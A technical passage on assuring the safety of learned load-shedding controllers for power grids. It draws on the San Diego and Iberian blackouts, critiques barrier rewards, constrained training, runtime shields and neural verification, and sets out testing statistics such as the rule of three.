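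Real policies are only approximately optimal, and mainly for conditions like those in training. The PNNL scenarios begin with a short circuit that pulls voltage down. If every voltage reading were instead between 1.05 and 1.10 p.u. and rising, there would be little evidence from training about which action the network would take.

The cap on total load cuts may not prevent harm either. In the earlier three-bus example, every 100 MW cut raised voltage by 0.01 p.u., so a cap of 500 MW kept voltage at or below 1.05 p.u. from an assumed starting voltage of 1.00. If voltage starts at 1.04, the largest safe cut is 100 MW. If it starts at 1.06, no cut is safe, and a mistaken cut of 500 MW would raise it to 1.11 p.u., or 444 kV on a 400 kV grid. The cap therefore has to shrink as voltage rises.

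The oscillations before the blackout could also have misled a learned controller. Voltage at some substations dropped to 375 kV, or about 0.94 p.u., just below the 0.95 that the PNNL controllers are trained to restore. The slower oscillation took almost five seconds per swing, but the 2019 PNNL controller stores only one second of readings, so while voltage was falling, those readings could have looked like the start of a voltage collapse. Any customers it disconnected at 12:20 would probably still have been without power at 12:32, leaving the lines more lightly loaded just as voltage began to rise.

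### Defining where the controller may act

An owner can reduce these risks by stating the conditions in which the policy may act and adding a separate check that blocks it elsewhere. The range should cover more than voltage, as these cases show:

| Condition outside the range | Example | How to detect it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another cut would push voltage over its limit | Spain, 2025 | Add the expected rise to the latest reading | Block the cut |
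| The area has separated from the main grid | San Diego, 2011 | Compare frequency inside and outside the area | Leave load shedding to the under-frequency relays |
| Voltage is oscillating | Spain, 2025 | Look for regular swings over at least ten seconds | Block cuts unless voltage stays low for a full swing |
| A local network is sending power to the grid | Parts of Spain on a sunny day | Measure the direction of flow | Do not disconnect that network |

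The last row matters because solar panels can reverse the effect of load shedding. If a neighbourhood uses 30 MW while its panels produce 40 MW, disconnecting it removes 10 MW of supply from the grid.

The exact voltage limit also affects how early a check can block the policy. Just before the Granada disconnection, the grid voltage there was 417.9 kV, or about 1.045 p.u., and just afterwards voltages rose to 424 kV, or 1.06 p.u. A check set at 1.05 p.u. could have blocked the policy at that point, about 22 seconds before load shedding began, but one set at Spain's legal limit of 435 kV would not have blocked it until about one second before load shedding.

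The check must also work quickly. ENTSO-E's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 p.u. for 16 seconds, so it did not count as a violation, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). A check with the same 30-second threshold would have missed the overvoltage that led to the blackout.

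A check that is too sensitive could disable the controller in the emergencies the owner installed it to handle. For example, the check might block the policy when voltage briefly overshoots as stalled motors recover. The owner should therefore report both how often the check blocks the policy during ordinary low-voltage faults and how many unfamiliar events it catches.

Simple limits on individual readings can miss an unfamiliar combination of normal values. Albustami and Taha's screening method, which predicts whether one disconnection will cause others, is more cautious. When a plant's relay settings or measurements are too uncertain, the method classifies the data as insufficient instead of certifying that the plant will stay connected. In their simulations, no plant that the method certified disconnected within the period under study. A learned controller likewise needs to be able to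 decline to act when its data are insufficient.

Declining to act can do harm. In the San Diego island, load had to be cut urgently, and a rule that blocked all load shedding would have hastened the collapse. The check should therefore block only the learned policy and leave the conventional relays in service. Those relays failed in both blackouts, so this fallback might fail too, but engineers could at least study it in advance.

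### Studying automatic schemes together

In 2011 the transformer relays, the separation scheme, the under-frequency relays and the generators' protection acted one after another. Together they blacked out a city, even though each could work as its owner intended. PRC-012-2 now requires regular checks for harmful interactions between a remedial action scheme and other automatic equipment. For a learned controller, those checks should include generators' protection settings and islands that planners do not expect.

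Studies should also include operators' standard procedures. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that predefined actions to counter the oscillations made the high voltage worse. A planner could simulate each emergency procedure, then rerun the list of contingencies on the resulting grid to see whether the controller still behaves safely.

Missing data limits how realistic these studies can be. Bialek reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third group disconnected. Some owners told the panel that they had no fault records (McArdle, 2026, *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*). To add the Iberian blackout to a policy's training, a developer would therefore have to guess some of the settings that drove it.

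### Could an adaptive controller do better?

Supporters of learned control can point out that fixed thresholds failed in both blackouts. The Spanish relays responded to frequency but not to high voltage. A policy that received both measurements might cut load only where voltage was still low, or make smaller cuts and switch on reactors. Engineers cannot write a rule for every combination of failures, but a policy trained on thousands of them might learn a response that also works for new ones.

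This is plausible, but existing experiments provide only limited support. In 2022, Huang and colleagues designed policies to adapt to unfamiliar operating conditions, but the task was still the usual one of restoring low voltage by cutting load. Adapting to a new load level is much easier than recognising that the usual remedy has become harmful.

Developers would get better evidence by withholding whole types of event from training. They could, for instance, train a policy on low-voltage faults and oscillations and test it on islanding events and overvoltage cascades that another team designed. They should compare the policy with well-tuned relays, simple automatic reactor switching and no action, and report the worst result for each type of event as well as the average.

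Reconstructions of the 2011 and 2025 blackouts would be useful additions. The Iberian test should start by 12:32:00, before the main disconnections, and let the policy control reactors as well as load. If it started at 12:33:19 and allowed only load cuts, even an excellent policy would probably fail. Developers could use each reconstruction only once to test how the policy handles an unfamiliar event, because the event is no longer new to the policy after they adjust it in response to the result.

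## What safe-learning methods prove and what they leave open

A reconstructed blackout or a withheld event tests a controller on one case. A mathematical guarantee could cover a range of cases, including some nobody thought to simulate. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have tried to get one by putting a safety limit into the reward, training the policy under a constraint, checking each action before the controller carries it out, or proving properties of the trained network.

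A guarantee helps planners only if they know which events it covers, on which grid, and what it assumes about both.

### Barrier terms in the reward

At PNNL, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, added a penalty to the basic load-shedding reward that grows as voltage nears the recovery standard. For each monitored bus, the penalty is a fixed weight multiplied by this term:

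1 / (V − bound)²

V is the voltage at the bus, and the bound is the lowest voltage the standard allows at that moment. The term is infinite when V equals the bound.

The paper argues that because training raises the expected reward, that reward cannot fall to minus infinity, so the barrier term must be finite with probability one. The term is infinite at the voltage bound, and voltage would have to pass through the bound to break the standard. The paper therefore concludes that voltages will "almost surely" not violate the bounds, meaning with probability one.

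The conclusion does not follow. The term is infinite only at the bound itself and finite on both sides of it. These are its values once the standard requires 0.95 p.u.:

| Voltage | Meets the standard? | Barrier term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 p.u. | Yes | 100 |
| 0.97 p.u. | Yes | 2,500 |
| 0.93 p.u. | No | 2,500 |
| 0.85 p.u. | No | 100 |

A bus at 0.85 p.u., far below the standard, incurs a smaller barrier penalty than a healthy bus at 0.97. Below the bound, the barrier penalty shrinks as voltage falls further, and only the older part of the reward, which penalises the shortfall, counteracts this.

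Simulated voltage can also cross the bound without equaling it at any step, because a simulator calculates voltage only at separate time steps. If a bus is at 0.96 p.u. at one step and 0.94 at the next, the term is 10,000 both times, which is large but finite.

The argument would fail even with smaller time steps, because the lower voltage bound jumps from 0.80 to 0.90 p.u. half a second after the fault ends. A bus that stays at 0.86 p.u. meets the standard just before the jump and violates it just after, while the barrier term stays finite, rising from 278 to 625.

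Even a correct argument of this kind would cover only the training faults. Vu and colleagues trained on nine scenarios, so every other fault had zero probability in training. A controller could fail on all those other faults and still meet the "almost surely" standard.

The paper's evidence comes from the 39-bus test grid. As in the earlier PNNL training, the nine scenarios contain only six real faults, this time lasting 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. The paper compares the barrier controller with the standard one on two faults. After the training fault at bus 4, which the standard controller failed to handle, the barrier controller restored all four monitored buses in time. It also did better than the standard controller after a fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set. That result is encouraging, but one unfamiliar fault is far too little evidence to support a claim about probability.

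The term also has no upper limit on voltage. It falls from 100 at 1.05 p.u. to 25 at 1.15 p.u., so it slightly favours the kind of overvoltage that spread the Iberian blackout.

A one-sided term, such as a logarithm that has no value below the bound, would not reliably repair the method, because a voltage emergency often starts below the bound. Every policy would then score minus infinity until voltage recovered, so small and large violations would receive the same score during training.

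It is more sensible to keep the barrier as a training aid and drop the claim that it provides a guarantee. A penalty that makes a policy avoid the standard's limits can be useful even if it guarantees nothing. The reviewer would then judge the finished controller by its contingency results, as they would a controller trained with any other reward.

### Constraints on the average

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designers separate safety from the reward. Vu and colleagues used this approach in 2020. Their policy maximises the expected reward E[r] on the condition that an expected safety score E[f] is at least zero. The score f is positive when voltage is within its limits and negative when it is not. To train the policy, they combine the two in a formula called a Lagrangian:

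L = E[r] + λ × E[f]

The multiplier λ sets how much weight safety gets relative to reward. Training changes the policy to raise L and also adjusts λ. In this version, λ doubles after any iteration with a violation and halves after one without.

The weakness of the condition is that it applies to an average. From 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after a fault, the safety score is

f = 0.3² − (V − 1.2)²

where V is the voltage at the bus furthest from 1.2 p.u. The score is zero at 0.90 p.u., the lowest voltage the standard allows at that time. Suppose ten faults are equally likely.

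- In nine of them, the worst bus is at 0.95 p.u. Each scores 0.0275, which makes 0.2475 in total.
- In the tenth, the worst bus falls to 0.62 p.u. and scores −0.2464.
- The average is still slightly above zero, so the policy satisfies the condition.

The policy failed to prevent voltage collapse after one fault in ten. It would not meet the N-1 criterion, even with good results on the other nine.

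*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simpler illustration. A program can repeat an action that earns one point and does one unit of damage, or it can stop. If the designers limit the expected damage to 5 units, the best policy continues with a probability of 5/6 at each step. One run in six does no damage, but about one in six does 10 units or more. If they instead limit each run to 5 units of damage, the best policy does exactly 5 units in every run.

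Averages suit some limits, and *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must not exceed what is in the battery. Limits on voltage and line flow are different because they apply at every moment.

Designers can close much of this gap by choosing a cost that is never negative and setting its limit to zero. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a run has zero cost only if every state in it satisfies the safety rule. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if every run that can occur in training has zero cost, so safe runs can no longer offset unsafe ones.

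But training has to reach that zero. According to the same paper, the Lagrangian method ensures safety only once training converges, not during learning. The doubling rule does not guarantee convergence. Three iterations with violations multiply λ by eight, and three clean ones return it to its starting value. When the iterations run out, the algorithm returns its current policy, even if that policy has just broken the standard. The constrained policies in *RL2Grid* often broke their limits, which illustrates this risk. If one training fault is too severe for any amount of load shedding to fix, no policy can reach zero.

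When training succeeds, the guarantee covers only the faults on the training list. A reviewer could learn as much by running the finished policy on that list, which takes nine simulations for the PNNL controllers. Constrained training may produce a better policy, but it gives the reviewer no evidence beyond what a contingency study would provide.

### Shields that look one step ahead

A runtime shield checks actions while the controller is running. The simplest version simulates the grid one step ahead with the proposed action and blocks the action if the result would break a limit. The shield is separate from the policy, so it can catch a bad action even if training went wrong.

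*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests such a shield on small simulated grids. It is a short, unpolished preprint that still contains placeholder text, but it illustrates the method's main weakness. Malik calls safety a "runtime invariant", a condition that holds at every step whatever the policy does. In 20 tests on a 14-bus grid, the simulator forced a line out of service and the controller had to keep the other lines within their limits.

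| Controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading (the limit is 1) | Average number of blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with a shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with a shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield helped the ordinary policy survive about three times as long. But the average peak was 1.14, and if safety had been an invariant, no shielded run could have gone above 1. Malik also describes the shield as independent of the policy's quality, yet the two shielded policies had very different results. The shield blocked the two-level policy only about five times across all 20 tests, so that result is mostly due to the policy.

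The appendix suggests that the shield failed because the controller does nothing when the shield blocks an action, and its only other options are to disconnect single lines. In the earlier example of a city with three lines, losing one leaves the other two carrying 600 MW each, above their emergency limit of 500 MW.

- If the controller does nothing, the loading stays at 1.2.
- If it disconnects another line, the loading on the last one rises to 2.4.
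- If it cuts 200 MW of load, the loading falls to 1.0, but this action is not on its list.

The shield correctly blocks the second option, but the grid stays overloaded. Although the shield can prevent the controller from making an emergency worse, it cannot supply a remedy that the controller lacks.

Malik's shield also had access to the test simulator's own model of the grid. A utility's shield would have to rely on a model that might be as wrong as the western grid's model was in 1996. If simulating an emergency takes a minute, as in the earlier estimates, the shield's check would also be 600 times too slow for a controller that acts every tenth of a second. A simplified model could run in time but would be less accurate.

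Looking only one step ahead is especially risky when the danger builds gradually. After a fault, waiting another tenth of a second seldom breaks a limit by itself, so the shield would not block the delay. The policy could wait 20 times in a row, until too many motors had stalled for any load cut to restore the voltage in time. Malik acknowledges that such problems require a longer look ahead.

### Why doing nothing is not a safe fallback

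Stronger shields also check whether the system could still recover after the proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) lets the policy act only if a backup controller could afterwards return the system to a safe region within a set number of steps. The paper shows why this matters by comparing two starting points within the limits. The backup can recover from one, but from the other the system breaks a limit whatever the backup does.

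The paper's theorem limits the total probability of a violation over a fixed period. It assumes that the system starts in the safe region, that the backup can keep it there, and that the risks allowed at each step add up to no more than that limit. *RECREG* (2026) uses a similar risk budget but trains the backup alongside the main policy, so its shield may allow unsafe actions early in training.

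*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) guarantees a minimum probability of staying safe at each step, so the risk it allows over a whole emergency grows with the number of decisions. If that probability is 99.9 percent, a controller that makes 100 decisions in a ten-second emergency could leave the safe region in up to 9.5 percent of emergencies. To keep the total risk to 1 percent, the designers would have to allow a risk of only about 0.01 percent per decision.

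For a grid, the hardest part is finding the backup. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that one exists and does not cover how to design it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) can use an obvious backup because its examples involve a train, which can brake with full force and is usually safe once stopped.

In an emergency, a grid controller has no safe default like stopping. If it does nothing after a fault, stalled motors may pull the voltage down, but if it cuts as much load as it can, voltage may rise too high. The right fallback also depends on the event, since San Diego in 2011 needed fast load shedding and Spain in 2025 needed something to absorb reactive power.

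The assumption about the starting point is just as much of a problem, because a voltage emergency begins when a fault has already pushed the grid outside its normal limits. A planner could address this by using well-tuned relays as the backup and simulating them alone after every event on the contingency list. The backup works for the events that the grid survives in these simulations. For those events, the shield would only need to stop the policy from causing a blackout that the relays would have prevented. The theorem gives no guarantee for events that the relays cannot handle, which are the ones for which a utility would most want a better controller.

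### Filters for frequency and current

Some of the best grid research on shields uses control barrier functions. Despite the name, they work differently from the barrier term in a reward, because they restrict each command while the system is running. The designers define a safety margin h, such as the frequency minus 59.5 Hz, and require that it never shrink faster than in proportion to its size:

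rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If α is 1 per second, frequency may fall by at most 0.2 Hz per second at 59.7 Hz, by at most 0.05 Hz per second at 59.55 Hz, and not at all at 59.5 Hz. When the planned command would let frequency fall too fast, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that meets the rule. If the filter can always do this, frequency stays within its limit, which control engineers call forward invariance. *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025) applies this method to grids with several control areas.

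*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) proves frequency safety for an ideal filter that accounts for the whole network. For a practical version, in which each inverter uses only its own estimates of frequency and its rate of change, the paper proves only a bound on the error. The practical filters contained the frequency in tests on the 39-bus grid, including detailed electromagnetic transient simulations, but frequency could still exceed its safe limit when a filter responded too slowly or an inverter reached its maximum power.

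This work is far stronger than the one-step shield, but it leaves for future work the extension of the filters to voltage and the study of delays in measurements and power output. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists related open problems, such as whether filters on different devices are compatible and whether a safe command always exists when energy is limited, since no filter can make an inverter deliver power it does not have.

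Proofs are easier when a device directly controls the quantity that must stay within a limit. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves that a filter keeps the current of one inverter below a hard maximum at all times. An inverter can set its own current, whereas a load-shedding controller affects voltage only through motors, lines and generators it does not control.

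The advantage of simple shields is that a reviewer can read them. A rule such as "never cut more than 500 MW" needs no forecast and works whatever the policy outputs.

### Proofs and sampled checks

Papers on neural networks sometimes use "verification" to mean either a proof or a sampled check. A proof covers every point in a stated range, while a sampled check covers only the points tested and supports only statistical conclusions about the rest.

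*Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (Han, Xu and Zhang, 2026) relies on a sampled check. It trains neural networks to judge from local information whether a microgrid, a small power network that can run by itself, is stable after tiny disturbances. If a test of 40,000 samples turns up no counterexample, the paper calls the result "almost certainly correct". A fuller version of the work, *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), has a step named verification, which the networks pass if a set of samples contains no counterexample.

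The method did well on the grids it was trained for. But with one bus removed from the 123-bus microgrid, the stability conditions held fully in 40 of 42 cases, and a planner would want details of the other two.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that first trains a network on samples to act as a certificate, a function whose mathematical properties imply that the system is safe or stable. A solver then searches the whole range for a point where the certificate fails. Showing that no such point exists proves the certificate valid. The solver needs full knowledge of the system's equations, so the proof applies to the model and may not hold for the real system if the model is wrong. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) likewise separates training methods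 that satisfy a certificate's conditions only empirically from those that add a verification tool.

The proofs that cover the largest grids assume a steady state, so they leave out how the grid changes over time. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that predict the cheapest way to run a grid within its limits. They used bound propagation, which follows a range of inputs through the neural network to calculate a range that must contain the output.

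Suppose one step of a network calculates 2x − y, and both inputs are between 0.9 and 1.0. The output must be between 0.8 and 1.1. If x and y are always equal, the true range is only 0.9 to 1.0, so the calculated range is correct but too wide. Verification tools narrow it by splitting the input ranges into smaller ones, which takes more computing time.

The team tested grids of up to 793 buses, with each load between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value. On the largest grid, these were the worst voltage violations for two versions of the network:

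| Training | Worst violation in 5,000 samples | Verified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 p.u. | 53 p.u. |
| With a penalty for worst-case violations | 0.05 p.u. | 0.35 p.u. |

The true worst case for the second network is between 0.05 and 0.35 p.u. Giraud and colleagues accept that a bound of 0.35 may be too high for widespread use, and a grid whose voltage was that far out of range would probably be collapsing. The bound of 53 p.u. is physically meaningless and mainly reflects how wide the calculated ranges became. Still, the penalty made the bound about 150 times smaller. On the 57-bus grid, the team also proved that the network's predictions never exceed any line's limit.

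These proofs apply to the network's predictions, which may not match the grid. For the second network on the 793-bus grid, the predicted voltages implied individual loads that were off by about 15 percent on average. The equations also assume a fixed set of lines, so a reviewer would have to repeat the verification for each outage. The method covers only steady operation, so it cannot show whether motors stall in the second after a fault.

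To prove that a small system that changes over time will settle at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always falling. If such a function exists, the system must return to the target.

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into the training of a neural network that makes wind turbines support frequency. The proof covers a linear model with four state variables, the numbers that describe the system at a given moment. It establishes that frequency settles, but not how far it falls first. In tests on the same model, frequency sometimes dipped slightly below its limit because the network did not copy its training examples perfectly.

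In a simulation of a detailed 33-node microgrid with two diesel generators, a sudden power shortage of 0.75 MW lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and to about 59.5 Hz, the chosen limit, with it. This is a good result, but it comes from simulation. The tested controller also ignored very small signals, a feature that the stability proof does not include.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, handled nonlinear systems, but only with three state variables. Their two examples were an iron ball held in the air by a magnet and a standard chaotic system. Their solver divides the range of states into small boxes and checks each one, but the check is inconclusive very close to the target, so they analyse that area separately. That analysis uses a number that is the largest value among many samples, not a proven maximum.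 The proof would no longer hold if the true maximum were about 1.5 times the sampled value for the magnet, or about eight times for the chaotic system. They also assume that they know which mathematical terms can appear in the system's equations.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) presents a method that uses no sampling. In less than ten minutes of training, the method produced a controller for a small drone with ten state variables and a proof that the drone's possible paths converge as long as they stay within a certain region. The final check covers 2ⁿ cases for n state variables, or 1,024 for the drone.

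The number of cases to check doubles with every added variable. The 39-bus test grid has ten generators. With two variables per generator, the check covers about a million cases, which is manageable. With four, it covers about 1.1 trillion, not including any variables for loads such as air conditioners. Better methods may reduce the work, as this team did for the drone when it replaced an earlier check that would have needed more than 10³⁰ cases.

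| Work | Largest system | Behaviour covered | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraud and colleagues | 793-bus grid | Steady operation | Proof, with wide bounds |
| Han and colleagues | 123-bus microgrid | Very small disturbances | Sampled check |
| Kamal and colleagues | Four state variables | Linear frequency changes | Proof of stability, with limits tested in simulation |
| Hu and colleagues | Three state variables | Nonlinear motion | Proof that relies on one sampled number |
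| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Ten state variables | Nonlinear motion | Proof |

None of these proofs covers the conditions in which a learned load-shedding controller has to work: a large grid in the seconds after a fault, with motors stalling and relays disconnecting lines.

### What could be proved about a load-shedding policy

A reviewer does not need a proof about the whole grid to benefit from these tools. Some useful properties concern only the policy's inputs and outputs, so no simulator error can undermine them. For a PNNL-type controller, a developer could try to prove these:

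- If all voltage readings have been between 0.97 and 1.05 p.u. for the past second, the policy orders no cut.
- If any reading is above 1.05 p.u., it orders no cut.
- If every reading has been below 0.80 p.u. for the past second, it orders at least a stated minimum cut, provided that enough load is still connected.

The size of the policy should not prevent verification. The 2019 PNNL controller takes 110 inputs, while the largest network that Giraud and colleagues verified takes about 1,000 and has three layers of 250 neurons. The barrier controller would be harder to verify because its network has internal memory, and a proof would have to cover every state the memory could be in.

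Such proofs would remove one of the planner's main worries about neural policies, that a policy's behaviour in a test at 0.80 p.u. may not indicate how it will behave at 0.75 p.u. They would also give the reliability coordinator part of the written statement of expected behaviour needed to review a real operation. But they would not show that the minimum cut is large enough to save the grid, which depends on how the motors and generators respond.

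### The combination closest to grid practice

Grid rules require an assessment of what happens if a scheme acts wrongly and what happens if it fails to act. No single method covers both cases, but a learned policy could run inside a simple shield, with conventional relays as backup. A reviewer could then check each part in a different way.

| Part | What it guards against | How a reviewer can check it |
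|---|---|---|
| Written limits on load cuts, outside the policy | Cutting too much | Read the rule and simulate the largest cut it allows |
| Proven properties of the policy | Acting on normal readings or ignoring a clear collapse | Rerun the proof on the approved version |
| Conventional relays with longer delays | The policy doing nothing | Simulate every listed event with the policy switched off |
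| Contingency study of the whole scheme | Cuts in the wrong place or at the wrong time | Simulate every listed event with the policy running |

In the earlier example of three buses, the shield could combine the 500 MW cap on total cuts with a limit on each new cut that shrinks as voltage rises:

10,000 MW × (1.05 − highest voltage reading)

The shield would have to subtract from the allowance any cuts that the controller has ordered but that do not yet show in the readings. Otherwise, a controller that acts every tenth of a second could use the same allowance several times.

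The planner also has to check how each outage changes the effect of a cut. Suppose that after one line is lost, every 100 MW cut raises voltage by 0.02 p.u. instead of 0.01. A cut of 500 MW would then raise it from 1.00 to 1.10, so the cap has to fall to 250 MW and the multiplier to 5,000. If some emergencies need more than 250 MW, the relays have to cut the rest, or the owner has to find a way for the shield to detect the outage and switch between two sets of limits.

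The table omits barrier terms and constrained training because they affect how good the policy is likely to be, which a reviewer can judge from the finished policy. The methods in the first three rows would protect the grid even from a badly trained policy, as long as the planner's model is sound and the relays can handle the event alone. None of the methods here can prove that the policy would restore voltage sooner or disconnect fewer customers than the relays.

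## How much testing is enough, and in what order

Developers need tests to show that a learned policy would outperform relays. The number of tests depends on how rarely the policy is allowed to fail. An emergency scheme can fail by not acting when it should or by acting when it shouldn't, and a test for one kind of failure may reveal nothing about the other.

### A separate target for each kind of failure

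Engineers can count failures to act per emergency. If a policy does nothing, cuts too little or cuts too late in 1 emergency out of 100, it fails on 1 percent of demands. Mistaken actions are better counted per hour in service, because the grid is healthy for almost all of the time the controller runs.

An error rate per decision would be misleading. Over the 400 armed hours a year in the earlier example, a PNNL-type controller makes 14.4 million decisions. If it wrongly cut load in one decision in a million, it would be right 99.9999 percent of the time but still disconnect customers by mistake about 14 times a year.

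A combined score would also hide the trade-off between mistaken cuts and missed emergencies. A policy can avoid every mistaken cut by never acting, or catch every emergency by cutting load at every dip in voltage. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) notes that learned controllers for switching lines often settle on doing nothing, because the grid's normal layout is satisfactory most of the time. If most test runs contained no emergency, such a controller would get a very good combined score. Runs without an emergency should therefore count only towards the target for mistaken actions.

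The owner can set each target by the harm a failure would do. If well-tuned relays can save the grid when the policy does nothing, a failure to act means more customers lose power than necessary. A mistaken cut disconnects people who would otherwise have kept their power, and no backup can prevent that. With such relays in place, the target for mistaken cuts may need to be stricter.

NERC's rules for automatic schemes set no numerical failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns at chemical plants, offers a reference point for failures to act. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 1, a safety function may fail in 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 of the cases where it is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

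With two emergencies a year, a scheme that failed in one of every 10 would fail every five years on average, and one that failed in one of every 100 would fail every 50 years. Strictly, IEC 61508 uses these bands for functions needed at most once a year, and rates those needed more often by dangerous failures per hour. For software, the standard mainly sets requirements for how engineers develop and check it, so a good test record alone would not satisfy the standard.

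### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of emergencies and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

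p ≈ 3/n

If a controller passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 20 tests, the rule gives 15 percent and the exact equation gives 13.9 percent, so a controller that handled all 20 test emergencies could still fail in about one emergency out of seven.

| Level in IEC 61508 | Highest failure rate on demand | Clean tests needed | Years needed at two real emergencies a year |
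|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 15 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |

Nobody can wait 15,000 years, or even 150, so most of the evidence about failures to act has to come from simulation.

With one failure among n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000. If the developers retrain the policy to fix the failure, the earlier passes came from a different policy, so the count starts again with new test cases.

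The same rule works for mistaken cuts, with hours in place of tests. If the owner will accept one mistaken cut in 50 years, and the controller is armed 400 hours a year, the limit is one mistaken cut in 20,000 armed hours. Showing that the controller meets this limit takes 60,000 hours without a mistaken cut.

### Why thousands of simulated tests may count as ten

The rule of three requires independent tests, and simulated tests are rarely independent. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues worked with ISO New England, which runs the grid in the northeastern United States. They used a simulation of that grid to train a controller to correct voltage. They then tested it on 5,000 scenarios with outages it had not seen in training, and it corrected the voltage in a single step every time.

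For 5,000 tests, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.06 percent. But the 5,000 scenarios contained only ten different contingencies, which the team combined with varying levels of demand and generation. If the contingency mostly determines whether the controller succeeds, the team ran closer to ten tests, and the bound is 26 percent. Even that is optimistic, because the team selected the ten contingencies rather than drawing them at random.

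All 5,000 scenarios also came from one model of the grid. Suppose a policy passes 30,000 independent runs, so its failure rate in the simulator is probably below 1 in 10,000. Suppose also a 5 percent chance that the simulator misrepresents stalled motors, and that the policy would then fail in one real emergency out of five. The overall chance of failure is at least 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent, which is a hundred times the simulated bound. Another million runs in the same simulator would not reduce that risk.

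Testing in a second, different model would provide more evidence. In a limited version of this test, Shi and colleagues trained controllers on a 200-bus grid model in which the impedance of every line (its opposition to current) was wrong by up to 20 percent. The controllers still performed close to the best possible level on the correct model. That is encouraging for routine voltage control, but the errors in the western model in 1996 were not in line impedance.

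### Looking for failures on purpose

Random tests are inefficient when dangerous events are rare. Suppose 1 emergency in 1,000 involves a double line failure and a stuck breaker, and the policy fails in 2 percent of those. A random set of 30,000 emergencies would contain about 30 such events, and the policy would more likely than not pass them all.

The developer could instead run that event 10,000 times with different loads and fault locations, which would produce about 200 failures. The event happens in 1 in 1,000 emergencies, so its 2 percent failure rate adds 1 failure in 50,000 emergencies to the total. This is a simple form of importance sampling, in which testers run rare events more often than they happen and then correct for the extra runs.

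The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequency is. If a hurricane raised the share of such events to 1 in 50, they would add 1 failure in 2,500 emergencies. Developers should report the failure rate for each type of event as well as the weighted total, so that a planner can recalculate the total for other frequencies.

Another method, multilevel splitting, works towards a failure in stages. The developer runs 1,000 emergencies, keeps those in which voltage falls below a first threshold, and restarts slightly varied copies of them to see which fall below a lower one. If a tenth of the runs pass each of four thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the developer has found it with 4,000 runs. The same number of random runs would more likely than not have missed it. But splitting works only when a failure develops gradually. A neural policy might handle every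 nearby case well and fail abruptly on one unusual pattern of voltages, and the earlier stages would not steer the search towards that pattern.

An adversarial search looks directly for cases the policy handles badly. A program varies the fault's location and duration, the mix of loads and the sensor delays, and keeps the changes that make the policy do worse.

An experiment by Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, suggests that a search for conditions in which a controller does harm would often find some. Their controller, which won a 2022 competition organised by the French operator RTE, used a forecast to plan a day of switching. The team then kept the plan but changed the wind power, trying only four changes, such as 10 percent less wind everywhere. More than three quarters of the planned actions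 still reduced congestion, but a few did much worse than doing nothing and caused potentially disastrous overloads. The plans included only switching, although the full controller could also have changed generation.

A search for failures can miss some, and it doesn't measure how often the ones it finds would happen. It is most useful if a separate team runs it and gives the developers only half of the failures. The team can then use the other half to test whether retraining fixed the underlying weakness or only the cases the developers saw.

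### A staged route to the live grid

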